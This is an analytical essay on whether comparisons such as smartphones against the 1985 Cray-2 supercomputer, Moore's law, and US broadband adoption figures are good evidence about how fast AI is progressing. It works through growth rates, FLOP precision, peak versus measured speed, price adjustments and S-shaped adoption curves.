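# Whether comparisons of past and present technology are evidence about the rate of AI progress

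## What the comparisons are used to argue

Writers who argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will advance rapidly often cite comparisons of past and present technology as evidence. Some comparisons concern hardware. For example, a current phone does more arithmetic per second than a supercomputer of the 1980s. Others concern adoption, the share of people or households that use a technology. Few American homes had broadband in 2000, and most have it today. Whether these comparisons are good evidence depends on what each one measures and what else must be true for that measurement to be relevant to AI.

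In *AI Progress In Cell Phones (Shortpost)*, the blogger affablyevil compares two phones for readers who do not follow the industry. The IBM Simon of 1994 had one processor core running at 16 megahertz. The iPhone 16 of 2024 has six cores, the two fastest running at 4 gigahertz. Multiplying clock speed by number of cores gives a roughly 1,000-fold gain in thirty years. The blogger puts the increase in training compute from the ChatGPT model of 2022 to GPT-5 of 2025 at 1,000-fold too, and asks readers to imagine going from the Simon to the iPhone 16 in three years. Such comparisons more often use a Cray-2 supercomputer as the old machine, as in Hackaday's *modern smartphone vs 80s supercomputer* (2026).

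In *The next decades might be wild*, the AI researcher Hobbhahn (2022) compared the adoption of AI to that of computers and smartphones. He wrote that a person in 1990 or 2000 would probably have found it wild to hear that smartphones and computers would outnumber people by 2020. He suggested that the same could happen with AI, so that by 2050 there are more human-level AIs than humans. After a reader objected to the dates, Hobbhahn moved the starting point for computers back to 1980, which lengthened the period of change from thirty years to forty.

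### Four conclusions and their missing premises

In the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has long forecast AI from trends in computing, reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. He adds that smartphones went from barely existing to being with people constantly, that AI has achieved breakthroughs sooner than experts expected, and that the trend in computing should continue. He combines four conclusions, though a reader can accept one and doubt the next: computers became much faster, technology in general changes quickly, AI is improving quickly now, and AI will go on improving at a similar rate.

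The comparison almost directly implies that computers became much faster. It assumes only that the two figures count the same thing and that each machine fairly represents its time. Even these assumptions need some care, since the Simon comparison, as affablyevil admits, leaves out that one cycle of a modern chip does far more work than one cycle of an old chip. The factor of 1,000 is therefore probably too low.

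Examples from computers and phones show that technology in general changes quickly only if computers and phones are typical technologies. Communications of the ACM's *What Past Computing Breakthroughs Teach Us About AI* starts from the claim that all revolutions follow a certain pattern, lists programmable computers, the internet, personal computers and open-source platforms, and places AI on the same path. Every item on the list comes from computing, and every item succeeded. Because the list leaves out promising technologies that stalled, it cannot show how often such technologies spread. Different measures of technology also change at different speeds. *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, a slide deck by the computer scientist Hennessy (2026), charts how many years various technologies took to reach half of US households, as well as chip performance, the cost of training AI and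 scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for testing models). A reader who wants to infer the pace of benchmark gains from the pace of household adoption has to supply the argument connecting them.

A comparison with an older technology supports the claim that AI is improving quickly now only if whatever drove the older technology also drives AI, strongly, and is still at work today. An analogy alone does not show this. In *Today's AI is tomorrow's dial-up!*, the futurist Carroll likens the chatbots of 2024 to dial-up modems and present systems to broadband. His evidence is that leading models went from taking in 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once to taking in millions. That fact about AI would be just as informative without the comparison to modems.

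The argument that improvement will continue at a similar rate also needs the premise that the causes of progress will keep growing as they have. Kurzweil expects computing to keep getting cheaper even after transistors are replaced. Newman, in *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, argues that chipmakers repeatedly found ways around obstacles and that the AI industry now has similar momentum. Given the progress from 1975 to 2025, he finds it hard to believe that another fifty years would not bring extremely powerful AI, which could happen even at a slower pace than today's. The futurist Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, expects AI progress to be very rapid by the standards of nearly any other technology, but argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so past speed does not guarantee future speed.

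### From two measurements to a yearly rate

Two measurements and the time between them are enough to calculate an average rate. The annual factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies each year, on average:

annual factor = (new / old)^(1/years)

The doubling time, with ln standing for the natural logarithm, is:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(annual factor)

If a hypothetical machine performed 100 operations a second in 1990 and its successor performed 6,400 in 2020, speed increased 64-fold in thirty years. The annual growth factor is 64^(1/30), or about 1.15, so speed grew about 15% a year and doubled every five years. "Sixty-four times faster" and "15% faster each year" describe the same history, but the first sounds far more dramatic because it includes thirty years of compounding. At the same annual rate, the multiple would pass 4,000 after sixty years.

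The phone comparison in affablyevil's post gives a similar result. A factor of 1,000 over thirty years is growth of about 26% a year, or a doubling every three years. For the AI models, the post gives about 3 × 10^23 operations for the older one and about 10^26 for GPT-5. The ratio of those figures is about 330, not 1,000, but over three years that is still nearly sevenfold growth a year, or a doubling every four months or so, which is much faster than the phones. The evidence for this faster growth comes entirely from the AI figures, since someone who used phones as a guide to AI would predict growth of only 26% a year.

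A forecast stated as a total multiple can also hide a change of pace. In *Expect exponential progress*, a 2008 essay in The Christian Science Monitor, Kurzweil compared a cellphone with the computer that MIT owned in 1965 and found a billionfold increase in computing per dollar over about four decades. He then predicted another billionfold increase in the next 25 years. The first increase works out to a factor of about 1.7 a year and the second to about 2.3, so the prediction requires a marked acceleration. Comparing the two machines cannot show whether growth was already accelerating, because without measurements in between, steady growth looks the same as a burst followed by a standstill.

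### Moore's law, and inputs as against outputs

Most hardware comparisons rest on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny switches that make up a processor. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recount that Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, tracked several quantities in the 1960s, including cost per transistor and logic speed, and that the number of transistors per chip followed a neat curve. The curve predicted so well that the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote it into the industry's formal roadmap, and from then on it was partly a plan that the industry worked to meet.

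In *Change that's too fast for humans*, Harper gives 2,300 transistors for Intel's first commercial microprocessor in 1971 and 92.2 billion for an Nvidia graphics chip in 2025. The count grew 40-million-fold in 54 years, or by a factor of about 1.38 a year, which means it doubled every 2.1 years. Harper treats this as a doubling of computing power, which Moore's law does not state. Transistor count, speed and price-performance (how much computing a dollar buys) can each grow at a different rate.

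All three describe an input to AI, such as chips, money or data, rather than the output, which is what the finished system can do. A developer can have far more of an input and still get a worse output. *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, in News India Times, gives an example from early aviation. In 1903 Samuel Langley had government funding and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft fell into the Potomac.

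People pay attention to inputs partly because they can count them. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis, names better algorithms, data, and compute (the amount of computation available for training) as the three drivers of AI. It tracks compute because it is "unusually quantifiable", but acknowledges that massive compute sometimes only exposes the weaknesses of current algorithms. Outputs are harder to measure. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that intelligence is difficult to define and measure even in humans. Where a good measure of output exists, forecasters can skip the inputs. Researchers who wrote a standard AI textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997.

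Hardware comparisons measure inputs, but writers easily turn them into claims about outputs. Kurzweil's 2008 essay measures past progress in computation per dollar, then predicts a billionfold increase in "capability". The affablyevil post finds that training compute rose and reports that AIs are getting "better/smarter/cheaper" by more than ten times a year. Compute figures don't show that a model is ten times better, and it is unclear what "ten times better" would mean.

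A more careful version of the argument distinguishes inputs from capabilities, then argues that they are linked. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, the economist Korinek (2024) reports that training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, doubled about every six months over the preceding decade. He writes that what matters economically is how such inputs translate into capabilities. To link the two, he relies on scaling laws, which are measured regularities in how much better a model predicts as its size and training data grow.

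Korinek's arithmetic also shows how small a part of the rise in compute comes from better chips, which are what a phone comparison picks up. Doubling every six months makes a 16-fold increase in two years. Moore's law accounts for a factor of two. The remaining factor of eight came from spending, which almost tripled every year, and if that continued a single training run could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. (How much of the improvement in AI itself traces back to hardware is a separate matter.)

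### When a fact counts as evidence

A fact is evidence for a conclusion if it is more probable when the conclusion is true than when the conclusion is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and it gives the strength of the evidence:

odds after learning the fact = odds before × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 3 changes odds of 1 to 1 into 3 to 1, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if the fact is striking.

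The fact that phones are faster than old supercomputers is very weak evidence that AI is advancing fast. If AI research had stalled, phone makers would still have wanted better chips for cameras, games and video, and a phone would still be faster than a Cray-2. The fact is close to certain whether or not AI is advancing fast, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The rate of chip improvement has also been a poor guide to the rate of AI progress historically. By Harper's counts, transistors per chip doubled about every 2.0 years from 1971 to 2000 and about every 2.25 years from 2000 to 2025. The counts mix different kinds of chip, so the small difference may mean little, but there is no sign of a speed-up. AI, by contrast, seems to have sped up. In Newman's account, AI progressed from 1975 to 2000 to beating a chess champion and to speech recognition that was only starting to be practical,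 while by 2025 it could converse on any subject and was surpassing elite humans in mathematics and coding competitions.

Hobbhahn's adoption comparison works somewhat better because he uses it to support a weaker claim. He reasonably suggests that if the spread of smartphones once sounded ridiculous, then sounding ridiculous is a weak reason to reject a forecast about AI. To use the comparison as a reason to believe the forecast, we would need to know how often ridiculous-sounding forecasts come true, including those about technologies that never arrived. Hobbhahn himself says robotics probably lags behind most expectations.

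The argument above held hardware fixed and varied only AI, but if compute drives AI, the two should vary together, and the phone is evidence about AI progress. Someone who does not yet know whether computing became cheap after the 1980s might give it a 50% chance. Suppose rapid AI progress has a 40% chance if computing became cheap and a 10% chance if it did not (the numbers are invented). Before hearing about phones, this person should put rapid AI progress at 25%. Learning about phones settles that computing became cheap and raises the estimate to 40%. In the terms of the test, cheap computing has a probability of 80% if AI is advancing rapidly and 40% if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 2.

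How much evidence the comparisons provide depends on the gap between the 40% and the 10%, which reflects how strongly AI depends on compute. There are serious reasons to think the gap is real. OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that, in many domains, more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that compute trends carry "genuine predictive signal" because they follow from hardware economics, and that scaling laws have proved regular. They also warn that the field has too few settled forecasts to check how reliable its methods are.

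But the reply works best for someone who doesn't know how much cheaper computers have become over the last forty years. Everyone else has presumably allowed for this already, so comparing another pair of machines should not change their view again. The phone is also only indirect evidence of how much compute AI developers can afford, so it adds almost nothing for anyone who has Korinek's figures for training compute, which give that information directly.

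Cheap computing may be better evidence of what level AI can reach than of how fast it progresses. Kurzweil has used it that way. In remarks reproduced in LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalls using the price-performance record in 1999 to predict human-level computers by 2029. If AI needs a certain amount of computing to reach a given level, that threshold could explain why decades of similar chip growth produced such different results. Reaching the level also takes software, as Kurzweil grants, and the prediction depends on putting the threshold in the right place. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* questions a later date in the same scheme, the one for the "singularity", his name for a profound transformation of human capability. Kurzweil ties it to when new hardware is a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence, but AI Impacts sees no clear reason why a particular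 event should happen at that total.

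## Phones against old supercomputers

The Cray-2 was the fastest computer in the world when Cray Research released it in 1985. US government laboratories used it to simulate aircraft in flight and to study nuclear weapons. BGR's *How Does An '80s Supercomputer Compare To A Modern iPhone?* gives its speed as 1.9 billion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the usual measure of a computer's arithmetic speed. A floating-point operation is one calculation, usually an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored to a fixed number of significant digits. BGR cites the website NanoReview's estimate of about 2,073 billion FLOP/s for the 2025 iPhone 17, which makes the phone 1,091 times as fast as the Cray-2.

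A factor of 1,091 over forty years is growth of about 19% a year, or a doubling every four years. That is surprisingly slow, since doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have multiplied speed by about a million.

The gap exists mainly because the two machines belong to different price classes. Moore's law describes the number of transistors on one chip. A Cray-2 was a stack of circuit boards in a tank of cooling liquid and cost millions of dollars. An iPhone contains one main chip, and its price also covers a screen, a battery and cameras. Much of the progress between 1985 and 2025 made computers cheaper and smaller, which a ratio of speeds doesn't measure.

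### The same comparison per dollar

Each Cray-2 sold for between $12 million and $17 million, according to Computer History Museum's *Smaller and Faster*. With the lower price, and $800 for the phone, the gain in arithmetic per dollar is:

(new speed / old speed) × (old price / new price) = 1,091 × (12,000,000 / 800) ≈ 16 million

Counting both speed and price, the annual growth factor is about 1.51, a doubling every 20 months, which is slightly faster than Moore's law. Speed contributes a factor of 1.19 a year and the lower price contributes 1.27, so the usual comparison, which counts only speed, leaves out more than half of the compound growth.

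The choice of price hardly changes the result. At $17 million, the annual factor is 1.53. Hackaday's *NASA Shows Off Its Big Computer in 1986* (2018) puts the price at around $16 million, within the museum's range. Fortune (2016) reported a version of the comparison by the company WebpageFX that prices the Cray-2 at $32 million. That figure may already include inflation, but even without correcting for that, the annual factor only rises to 1.55.

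Adjusting for inflation also has little effect on the annual factor. US consumer prices roughly tripled between 1985 and 2025, so $12 million in 1985 is about $36 million in 2025 money. This triples the gain per dollar, to about 49 million, but raises the annual factor only from 1.51 to 1.56 because the tripling is spread over forty years. A tenfold error in any of these figures changes the total multiple tenfold but the annual factor by only about 6%.

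Memory can be used to check whether dividing by price corrects for the difference in class. A 1985 Cray brochure lists 256 million words of 64 bits each, or about 2 gigabytes. The iPhone 17 has 8 gigabytes, according to the chip table in eustasy's *A19 Family*, so memory grew only fourfold in forty years. By contrast, the phone has about 8,000 times as much memory as a Tandy 4000 home computer, which Hackaday says cost $2,600 with one megabyte in 1988. Yet memory per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.32 a year from either starting point. The agreement is partly luck, since the Tandy's price left out the monitor and hard drive, but it suggests that the fourfold figure is so low because it compares different classes of machine.

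### The 11 trillion operations of the iPhone 12

An earlier version of the comparison, Adobe's *Fast-forward*, uses the iPhone 12 of 2020 and puts its speed at 11 trillion FLOP/s, about 5,000 times that of the Cray-2. If both Adobe and BGR were right, the 2020 phone would be five times as fast as the 2025 phone.

Apple (2020) does give the figure of 11 trillion, but for the Neural Engine, the part of the phone's A14 chip that handles machine learning. Apple calls them "operations", not floating-point operations, and does not state their precision (the number of bits used for each number). Hardware of this kind usually works with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, so the figure probably counts low-precision arithmetic.

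BGR's figure describes a different part of a phone chip, the graphics processor. In eustasy's table, the iPhone 17's graphics processor has up to 640 arithmetic units running at 1.62 gigahertz. If each unit completes one multiplication and one addition per cycle, the total is exactly BGR's number, 2,073.6 billion operations a second. The iPhone 17 also has a 16-core Neural Engine, according to Apple's *iPhone 17 Technical Specifications*. A fair comparison of the two phones would use the same part of each.

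SlashGear's *How Do Modern iPhones Stack Up Against An '80s Supercomputer?* applies Adobe's factor of 5,000 to the iPhone 17. A 2026 Hackaday article described the iPhone 17 as only slightly faster than the Cray-2, and readers pointed out that this was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Someone who looked up this comparison could therefore read that the phone is slightly faster, 1,091 times faster or 5,000 times faster.

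### Precision

A 64-bit floating-point number has about 16 significant decimal digits, and a 32-bit number about 7. Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs smaller circuits and moves less data, so a chip can do more of it each second. HMC-Tech's *Apple 5-Core A19 Full Specs* rates the iPhone 17's graphics processor at 1.88 trillion operations a second with 32-bit numbers, 3.76 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 15.05 trillion with 8-bit whole numbers. The processor's rated speed therefore varies eightfold with the number format. HMC-Tech's 32-bit figure is lower than BGR's because HMC-Tech assumes a slower clock.

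The Cray-2's 1.9 billion operations per second are 64-bit, while the phone's 2,073 billion are 32-bit. Scientists who simulate air flow or nuclear reactions often need the extra digits, because small rounding errors build up over billions of steps. A Hackaday reader notes that consumer graphics processors do little 64-bit arithmetic, so the phone would be well under 1,091 times as fast as the Cray-2 at 64-bit work.

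Low precision matters less for questions about AI, because neural networks tolerate short numbers well. The Cray-2 was built around 64-bit words and would probably have gained little from using shorter numbers, so Adobe's ratio of 5,000 may even be closer to the truth than BGR's for running a neural network. Adobe's mistake was to present the figure as FLOP/s, which implies that it measures the same arithmetic that made the Cray-2 famous.

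### Peak speed and measured speed

Both numbers in BGR's comparison are theoretical peaks. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who collected speed measurements of computers for decades, explains in *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* (1993) that a theoretical peak comes from a "paper computation" and not from running a program. Each Cray-2 processor can finish two operations per 4.1-nanosecond cycle, or 488 million a second, so four processors can finish 1,951 million. The manufacturer guarantees only that no program will run faster than this.

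Real programs ran below peak speed, sometimes far below it. A four-processor Cray-2 reached 62 million FLOP/s, about 3% of its peak, when it solved a system of 100 equations using standard code not adapted to the machine. It reached 1,406 million, or 72%, on 1,000 equations with code that experts had tuned by hand. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported 250 million "continuous" calculations a second for a newly installed Cray-2. Netlib's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Linpack Benchmark and Top500* attributes such gaps to many causes, including problem size, the compiler (the software that translates a program for the machine) and programmers' tuning effort.

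Comparing one peak with another is at least consistent. A writer who instead compared the phone's peak with the Cray-2's result on standard code would find the phone about 33,000 times as fast, or about 1,500 times as fast using the hand-tuned result. Supercomputer specialists knew these tricks well. The satirical *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses* (Bailey, 1991) advises researchers to quote only 32-bit results, compare their machines with Crays running unoptimised code, and pick an obsolete system as the rival. The phone comparison quotes only a 32-bit result and uses an obsolete rival, though probably unintentionally.

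### Memory and heat

Speed also depends on how quickly a machine moves numbers between its memory and its processors. The Cray-2 could move 64 gigabits a second, according to a Cray document that a former employee quotes in the comments on Hackaday's article. That is about one 64-bit number for every two operations at peak speed. The iPhone 17's memory delivers 68.3 gigabytes a second in eustasy's table, which is about one 32-bit number for every 120 operations.

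The phone can therefore get near its peak only on programs that do a lot of arithmetic with each number they fetch. On a program that works through a huge list and uses each number once, most of the phone's arithmetic units would sit idle, and its advantage over the Cray-2 would be closer to the ratio of their memory speeds, about nine. The former Cray employee argues that memory was the Cray-2's real strength, and suspects a few programs might still run about as well on it as on a phone.

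Heat also limits how long a phone can run at full speed, whereas the Cray-2's liquid cooling let it run at full load for long periods. A phone has no fan, and Notebookcheck's *Apple A19 GPU* warns that graphics tests lasting a few minutes overstate the performance an iPhone can sustain. The previous year's A18 Pro chip drew about 10 watts under heavy load but averaged only about 4 watts over longer use. Apple's *iPhone 17 Pro* page credits a new cooling system with up to 40% better sustained performance, which implies that heat had limited earlier phones.

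One error favours the supercomputer instead. BGR compares the Cray-2's power use of 150 to 200 kilowatts with 40 watts for the iPhone 17, but 40 watts is the phone's charging power. Its chip probably draws far less, so the improvement in energy use is larger than BGR suggests.

### Dongarra's test of the iPad 2

In 2011 Dongarra and his colleagues at the University of Tennessee avoided most of these problems by running Linpack on an iPad 2. The tablet solved the same kind of problem Dongarra had used to rank supercomputers, and Linpack's rules call for 64-bit arithmetic. The researchers measured the tablet's speed, so nobody had to rely on a theoretical peak.

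The team had tested only one of the iPad 2's two processor cores when the results came out. insideHPC's *Dongarra Runs LINPACK on the iPad2* (2011) reports Dongarra's estimate, based on that test, that both cores together would reach between 1.5 and 1.65 billion FLOP/s. That speed would have kept the iPad 2 on the list of the world's fastest supercomputers through 1994. The iPad 2 was about ten times as fast as the first iPad, released a year earlier.

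*Small and Powerful*, the University of Tennessee's own account of the test, reports that the iPad 2 matched a four-processor Cray-2. Dongarra's 1993 report supports this, listing the four-processor machine at 1.41 billion FLOP/s with hand-tuned code. Half of the tablet's speed was an extrapolation, and Linpack covers only one type of problem, which suits machines with fast arithmetic. But the test is a much better comparison than one between a 64-bit peak and a 32-bit peak.

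The test also gives a second estimate of the gain per dollar. The iPad 2 cost $499 in 2011, about 1/24,000 of the Cray-2's price, and its measured speed was slightly higher. Arithmetic per dollar therefore grew by a factor of about 1.48 a year over 26 years, compared with 1.51 in the iPhone 17 calculation. The two estimates are not fully independent because both use the Cray-2's price, but they use different devices, years and ways of measuring speed.

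### The choice of endpoints

The result of a two-point comparison, between one old machine and one new one, depends heavily on which machines the writer picks. The iPad 2 was hardly faster than the Cray-2, so a reader who saw only those two might conclude that computers had not become faster in 26 years. But in 2011, the year the iPad 2 came out, Japan's K Computer topped the list of the fastest supercomputers with 8.2 quadrillion FLOP/s on Linpack, according to Communications of the ACM (2011). That is nearly six million times the Cray-2's hand-tuned result, or growth of about 82% a year.

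| Newer machine | What it is compared on | Multiple of the Cray-2 | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPad 2 (2011) | Measured speed | about 1.1 | 1.00 |
| K Computer (2011) | Measured speed | 5.8 million | 1.82 |
| iPhone 17 (2025) | Memory | 4 | 1.04 |
| iPhone 17 (2025) | Peak speed | 1,091 | 1.19 |
| iPad 2 (2011) | Measured speed per dollar | about 27,000 | 1.48 |
| iPhone 17 (2025) | Peak speed per dollar | 16 million | 1.51 |

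The K Computer's rate of 82% a year is not a pure measure of technical progress either, because part of it reflects bigger budgets. Its builders spent far more than the price of a Cray-2. They also ran a much larger version of the Linpack problem, which suits a machine with many processors. The iPad 2 has the opposite problem, because its buyers spent far less than the price of a Cray-2. Dividing by price brings the results for the iPad and the iPhone close together.

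Joining two comparisons can also create a false change of pace. Putting the iPad 2's result next to BGR's figure for the iPhone 17 would show no growth for 26 years, then a gain of about 1,300-fold in 14. Part of that apparent gain arises because the iPad 2's result is a measured 64-bit speed, while the iPhone 17's figure is a theoretical 32-bit peak for its graphics processor.

Writers often use the Apollo Guidance Computer for comparison instead, which is remembered for steering astronauts to the Moon. Hackaday's 2026 article calls it a poor choice because it was the first computer made with integrated circuits and looks weak beside almost any modern chip. It also had to fit in a spacecraft, so it is a poor guide to how fast computers of the 1960s could be. Hackaday recommends an old supercomputer as a fairer comparison. A supercomputer is harder to beat, but the comparison then has to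 account for its price.

### The fall in the cost of arithmetic

Even with generous allowances for all these problems, arithmetic became much cheaper. If the iPhone 17 manages only a tenth of its quoted speed on 64-bit work, and heat cuts that to a third over long periods, the phone would be only about 36 times as fast as the Cray-2's theoretical peak. Both allowances are guesses. Under them, arithmetic per dollar would still have grown more than 500,000-fold in forty years, or by a factor of about 1.39 a year. The iPad 2 test gives a higher rate and doesn't require guesses about precision.

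Comparing these machines can narrow the growth rate only to a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.55 a year. Price series that reach back to 1940 are better for finding the exact rate and any changes in it. None of the figures measures AI itself. Even the Neural Engine's 11 trillion operations a second is only the speed of hardware that runs AI models.

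## Early broadband and other adoption figures

In March 2000, 1% of American adults had broadband at home. By June 2026, 78% did, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026). Both figures are adoption rates, so they measure how many people had broadband, not how well it worked. Wider adoption did not make cable modems faster and could even make them slower. CNNMoney's *Broadband access surges* (2000) explained that speeds fell when more people in an area went online.

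Many Americans were online despite the 1% figure. Pew Research Center found that 52% of adults used the internet in 2000. At home, most of them used dial-up, a much slower connection over an ordinary telephone line. *Home Broadband 2013* (Zickuhr and Smith, 2013) reports that 34% of adults had dial-up at home in June 2000 and 3% had broadband. By May 2013, 3% had dial-up and 70% had broadband. A writer can therefore make adoption look much faster by citing broadband, which grew 23-fold in those thirteen years, than by citing home internet of either kind, which roughly doubled, from 37% to 73%.

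Broadband was rare in 2000 mainly because companies had not finished building it. More than 90% of American homes could already get a cable line, CNNMoney reported, but cable companies were still spending an estimated $14 billion to upgrade their networks. Later the obstacles were price and lack of interest. Zickuhr and Smith cite a Census Bureau survey of July 2011, when about 98% of households could get broadband but only 69% used it. They also cite a 2009 survey that asked dial-up users what would make them switch. The most common answer was a lower price, at 35%, while 20% said nothing would and 17% were waiting for broadband to reach their area.

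Adoption also varied widely among people who were offered the same technology. In 2013, 89% of college graduates had broadband at home, compared with 37% of adults who had not finished high school.

Internet speeds can rise while adoption barely changes. Pew Research Center found that 77% of US adults had home broadband in 2021 and 78% in 2025. Over the same four years, the number of lines that could download at 940 megabits per second or more tripled, from 14 million to 42 million, according to the US Federal Communications Commission's *Internet Access Services* (2026). Faster or cheaper service attracts customers, but the adoption rate is a poor guide to how much faster or cheaper the service became.

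### How the definition of broadband changed

The number of people with broadband also depends on what counts as broadband. In August 2000 the FCC called a line "high-speed" if it carried more than 200 kilobits per second (0.2 Mbps) in at least one direction, and "advanced" if it did so in both. The FCC counted 4.3 million high-speed lines for June 2000, about 2.8 million of them advanced. By December there were 7.1 million high-speed lines and 4.3 million advanced ones, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *FCC Releases Data on High-Speed Internet Access*. The count of advanced lines was about six months behind the count of high-speed lines.

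The FCC later raised its threshold to 4 Mbps for downloads and 1 Mbps for uploads in 2010, and to 25 and 3 in 2015, as Converge Digest reported. The threshold has been 100 and 20 since 2024, according to the FCC's *Nineteenth Section 706 Report Notice of Inquiry* (2025). The minimum download speed is now 500 times what it was in 2000.

Each increase in the speed threshold reduced the measured availability of broadband. In 2012 the FCC's *Eighth Broadband Progress Report* found that 6% of Americans had no access to fixed broadband. Three years later the FCC (2015) put the share at 17%, although networks had improved, because it had adopted the 25 Mbps threshold. The effect was largest in rural areas, where 20% of Americans lacked access at 4 Mbps, 31% at 10 Mbps and 53% at 25 Mbps, according to the 2015 figures in Converge Digest.

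The choice of speed threshold still matters. The table gives the share of US homes and businesses that could get each speed in June 2025 from a cable, fibre, telephone or fixed wireless provider, excluding satellite providers.

| Minimum speed (download/upload) | How the FCC has used it | Share that could get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 Mbps in either direction | "High-speed" in 2000 | 98.9% |
| 25/3 Mbps | Threshold from 2015 | 97.8% |
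| 100/20 Mbps | Threshold from 2024 | 95.5% |
| 940/500 Mbps | Close to a long-term goal set in 2024 | 59.2% |

Subscriptions vary more. In the same month there were 92 home connections per 100 households at 25/3 Mbps or better, but only 71 at 100/20 or better. At most a fifth of fixed connections met the long-term goal of 1,000/500 Mbps, which the FCC proposed in 2025 to abandon. If "broadband" comes to mean that speed, a writer in 2050 could truthfully report that few Americans had broadband in 2025.

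Pew avoids the moving threshold by asking people what type of connection they have and counting any type faster than dial-up. It counts a 2001 cable modem and a 2026 fibre line the same way, so the rise from 1% to 78% leaves out nearly all the improvement in speed. The share also depends on what Pew excludes. In 2013 it excluded smartphones, and Zickuhr and Smith calculated that including them would have raised the share from 70% to 80%.

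### The S-shaped curve of adoption

The use of a successful technology usually grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs out of new users. The simplest formula with this shape is the logistic curve:

share at time t = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, the largest share the technology will ever reach. The date at which the share reaches half the ceiling is m, and r sets the speed of the spread. The curve has this shape if people pick up the technology from those who already have it, because growth then depends both on the number of users and on the number of people left to convert:

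growth rate = r × (1 − share/K)

When almost nobody has the technology, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. By the midpoint the growth rate has fallen by half, but adoption looks fastest then because the share is gaining the most percentage points per year.

Pew's broadband series follows such a curve for several years. With a ceiling of 80%, r at 0.5 and the midpoint at the start of 2006, the formula gives 7% for March 2001, 16% for March 2003 and 42% for March 2006. Pew found 6%, about 16% and 42% in those months.

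In the year to March 2006, the share of adults with broadband rose from 29% to 42%. A forecaster who looked only at that year and assumed the share would keep gaining 13 points a year would have predicted that every adult would have broadband by the autumn of 2010. Assuming the same percentage growth each year instead, the forecaster would have predicted that the share would pass 100% in the summer of 2008. Pew found that the actual share was 58% in August 2008 and 60% in September 2010.

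A forecaster who knew about S-shaped curves would have done better, but still not well. Even with a ceiling of 80% that comes from hindsight, the curve above predicts 78% for May 2013, when the true figure was 70%. A forecaster can learn almost nothing about the ceiling from early data. While the share is small, the formula is close to K × e^(r(t − m)), and doubling K has the same effect as moving the midpoint earlier by ln 2 / r, or about 1.4 years here. A technology that will level off at 40% of the population can therefore look the same at first as one that will level off at 80%.

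Adoption of any technology has to level off because it can't exceed 100% of people. Chip speeds and AI capabilities have no such built-in limit, so the flattening of the broadband curve is no reason to expect AI progress to flatten. Likewise, the steep early part of an adoption curve is no reason to expect rapid AI progress.

### Who would have been surprised?

Hobbhahn's comparison in *The next decades might be wild* depends on the claim that the number of computers and smartphones in 2020 would have sounded wild to someone in 1990 or 2000. One reader thought the passage was worth memorising because it gets past people's tendency to reject whatever sounds absurd.

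Another reader called the passage incorrect, saying that personal computers had reached 20% of the British market in 1990 and 40% in 2000, and that the web had reached 40% of North Americans by 2000. The reader argued that anyone who had heard of Moore's law in 1990 would not have been very surprised to find small computers everywhere thirty years later, and that the internet's growth was obvious by 2000. The reader accepted that someone in 1980 might have been surprised, which is why Hobbhahn moved his starting date.

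American data broadly support the objection. The Census Bureau found a computer in 15% of US households in 1989 and 51% in 2000. Pew found that 52% of adults were online in 2000, which is higher than the reader's 40%. The objection is weaker for smartphones, which hardly existed in 2000. By 2013, 56% of American adults owned one. The objection also relies on data from rich countries, whereas Hobbhahn's claim was about the whole world. A person who saw computers in half of American homes in 2000 could still have doubted that billions of people in poorer countries would soon carry one.

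A third participant asked what the average pundit or technology worker expected at the time. Some well-known futurists did predict that small devices would be everywhere. A trend can be obvious in hindsight without anyone having noticed it. Ownership figures cannot answer the question, because they record what people had bought, not what they expected. Polls or published forecasts from 1990 would be better evidence, though even proof that nearly everyone was surprised would not make Hobbhahn's AI forecast likely.

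### The habit of underestimating exponential growth

Hobbhahn explained the supposed surprise by saying that people are bad at predicting exponential growth. Psychologists have good evidence for this. In experiments published in 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a short series of numbers and asked them to continue it by intuition. In a typical problem, a pollution index stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and participants had to guess its value five years later. The index multiplies by about 2.7 every year, so the answer is about 22,000.

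Most people guessed far too low. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise the 1975 results with a simple model. If the true annual factor is e^b, people answer as if it were:

perceived annual factor = α × e^(βb)

With no bias, α and β would both be 1. For most participants, β was only about 0.2 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw a graph, while α varied from person to person. Someone with an α of 1 who saw numbers would perceive the pollution index as growing by a factor of 1.22 a year instead of 2.7, and would guess about 400. If the same person saw a graph, they would guess about 180.

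The mistake is hard to correct. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that showing people more of the series does not help. Knowing about the problem does not help either. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes an experiment on epidemics in which more than 80% of the participants who estimated case numbers expected others to guess too low, but the participants still showed the bias.

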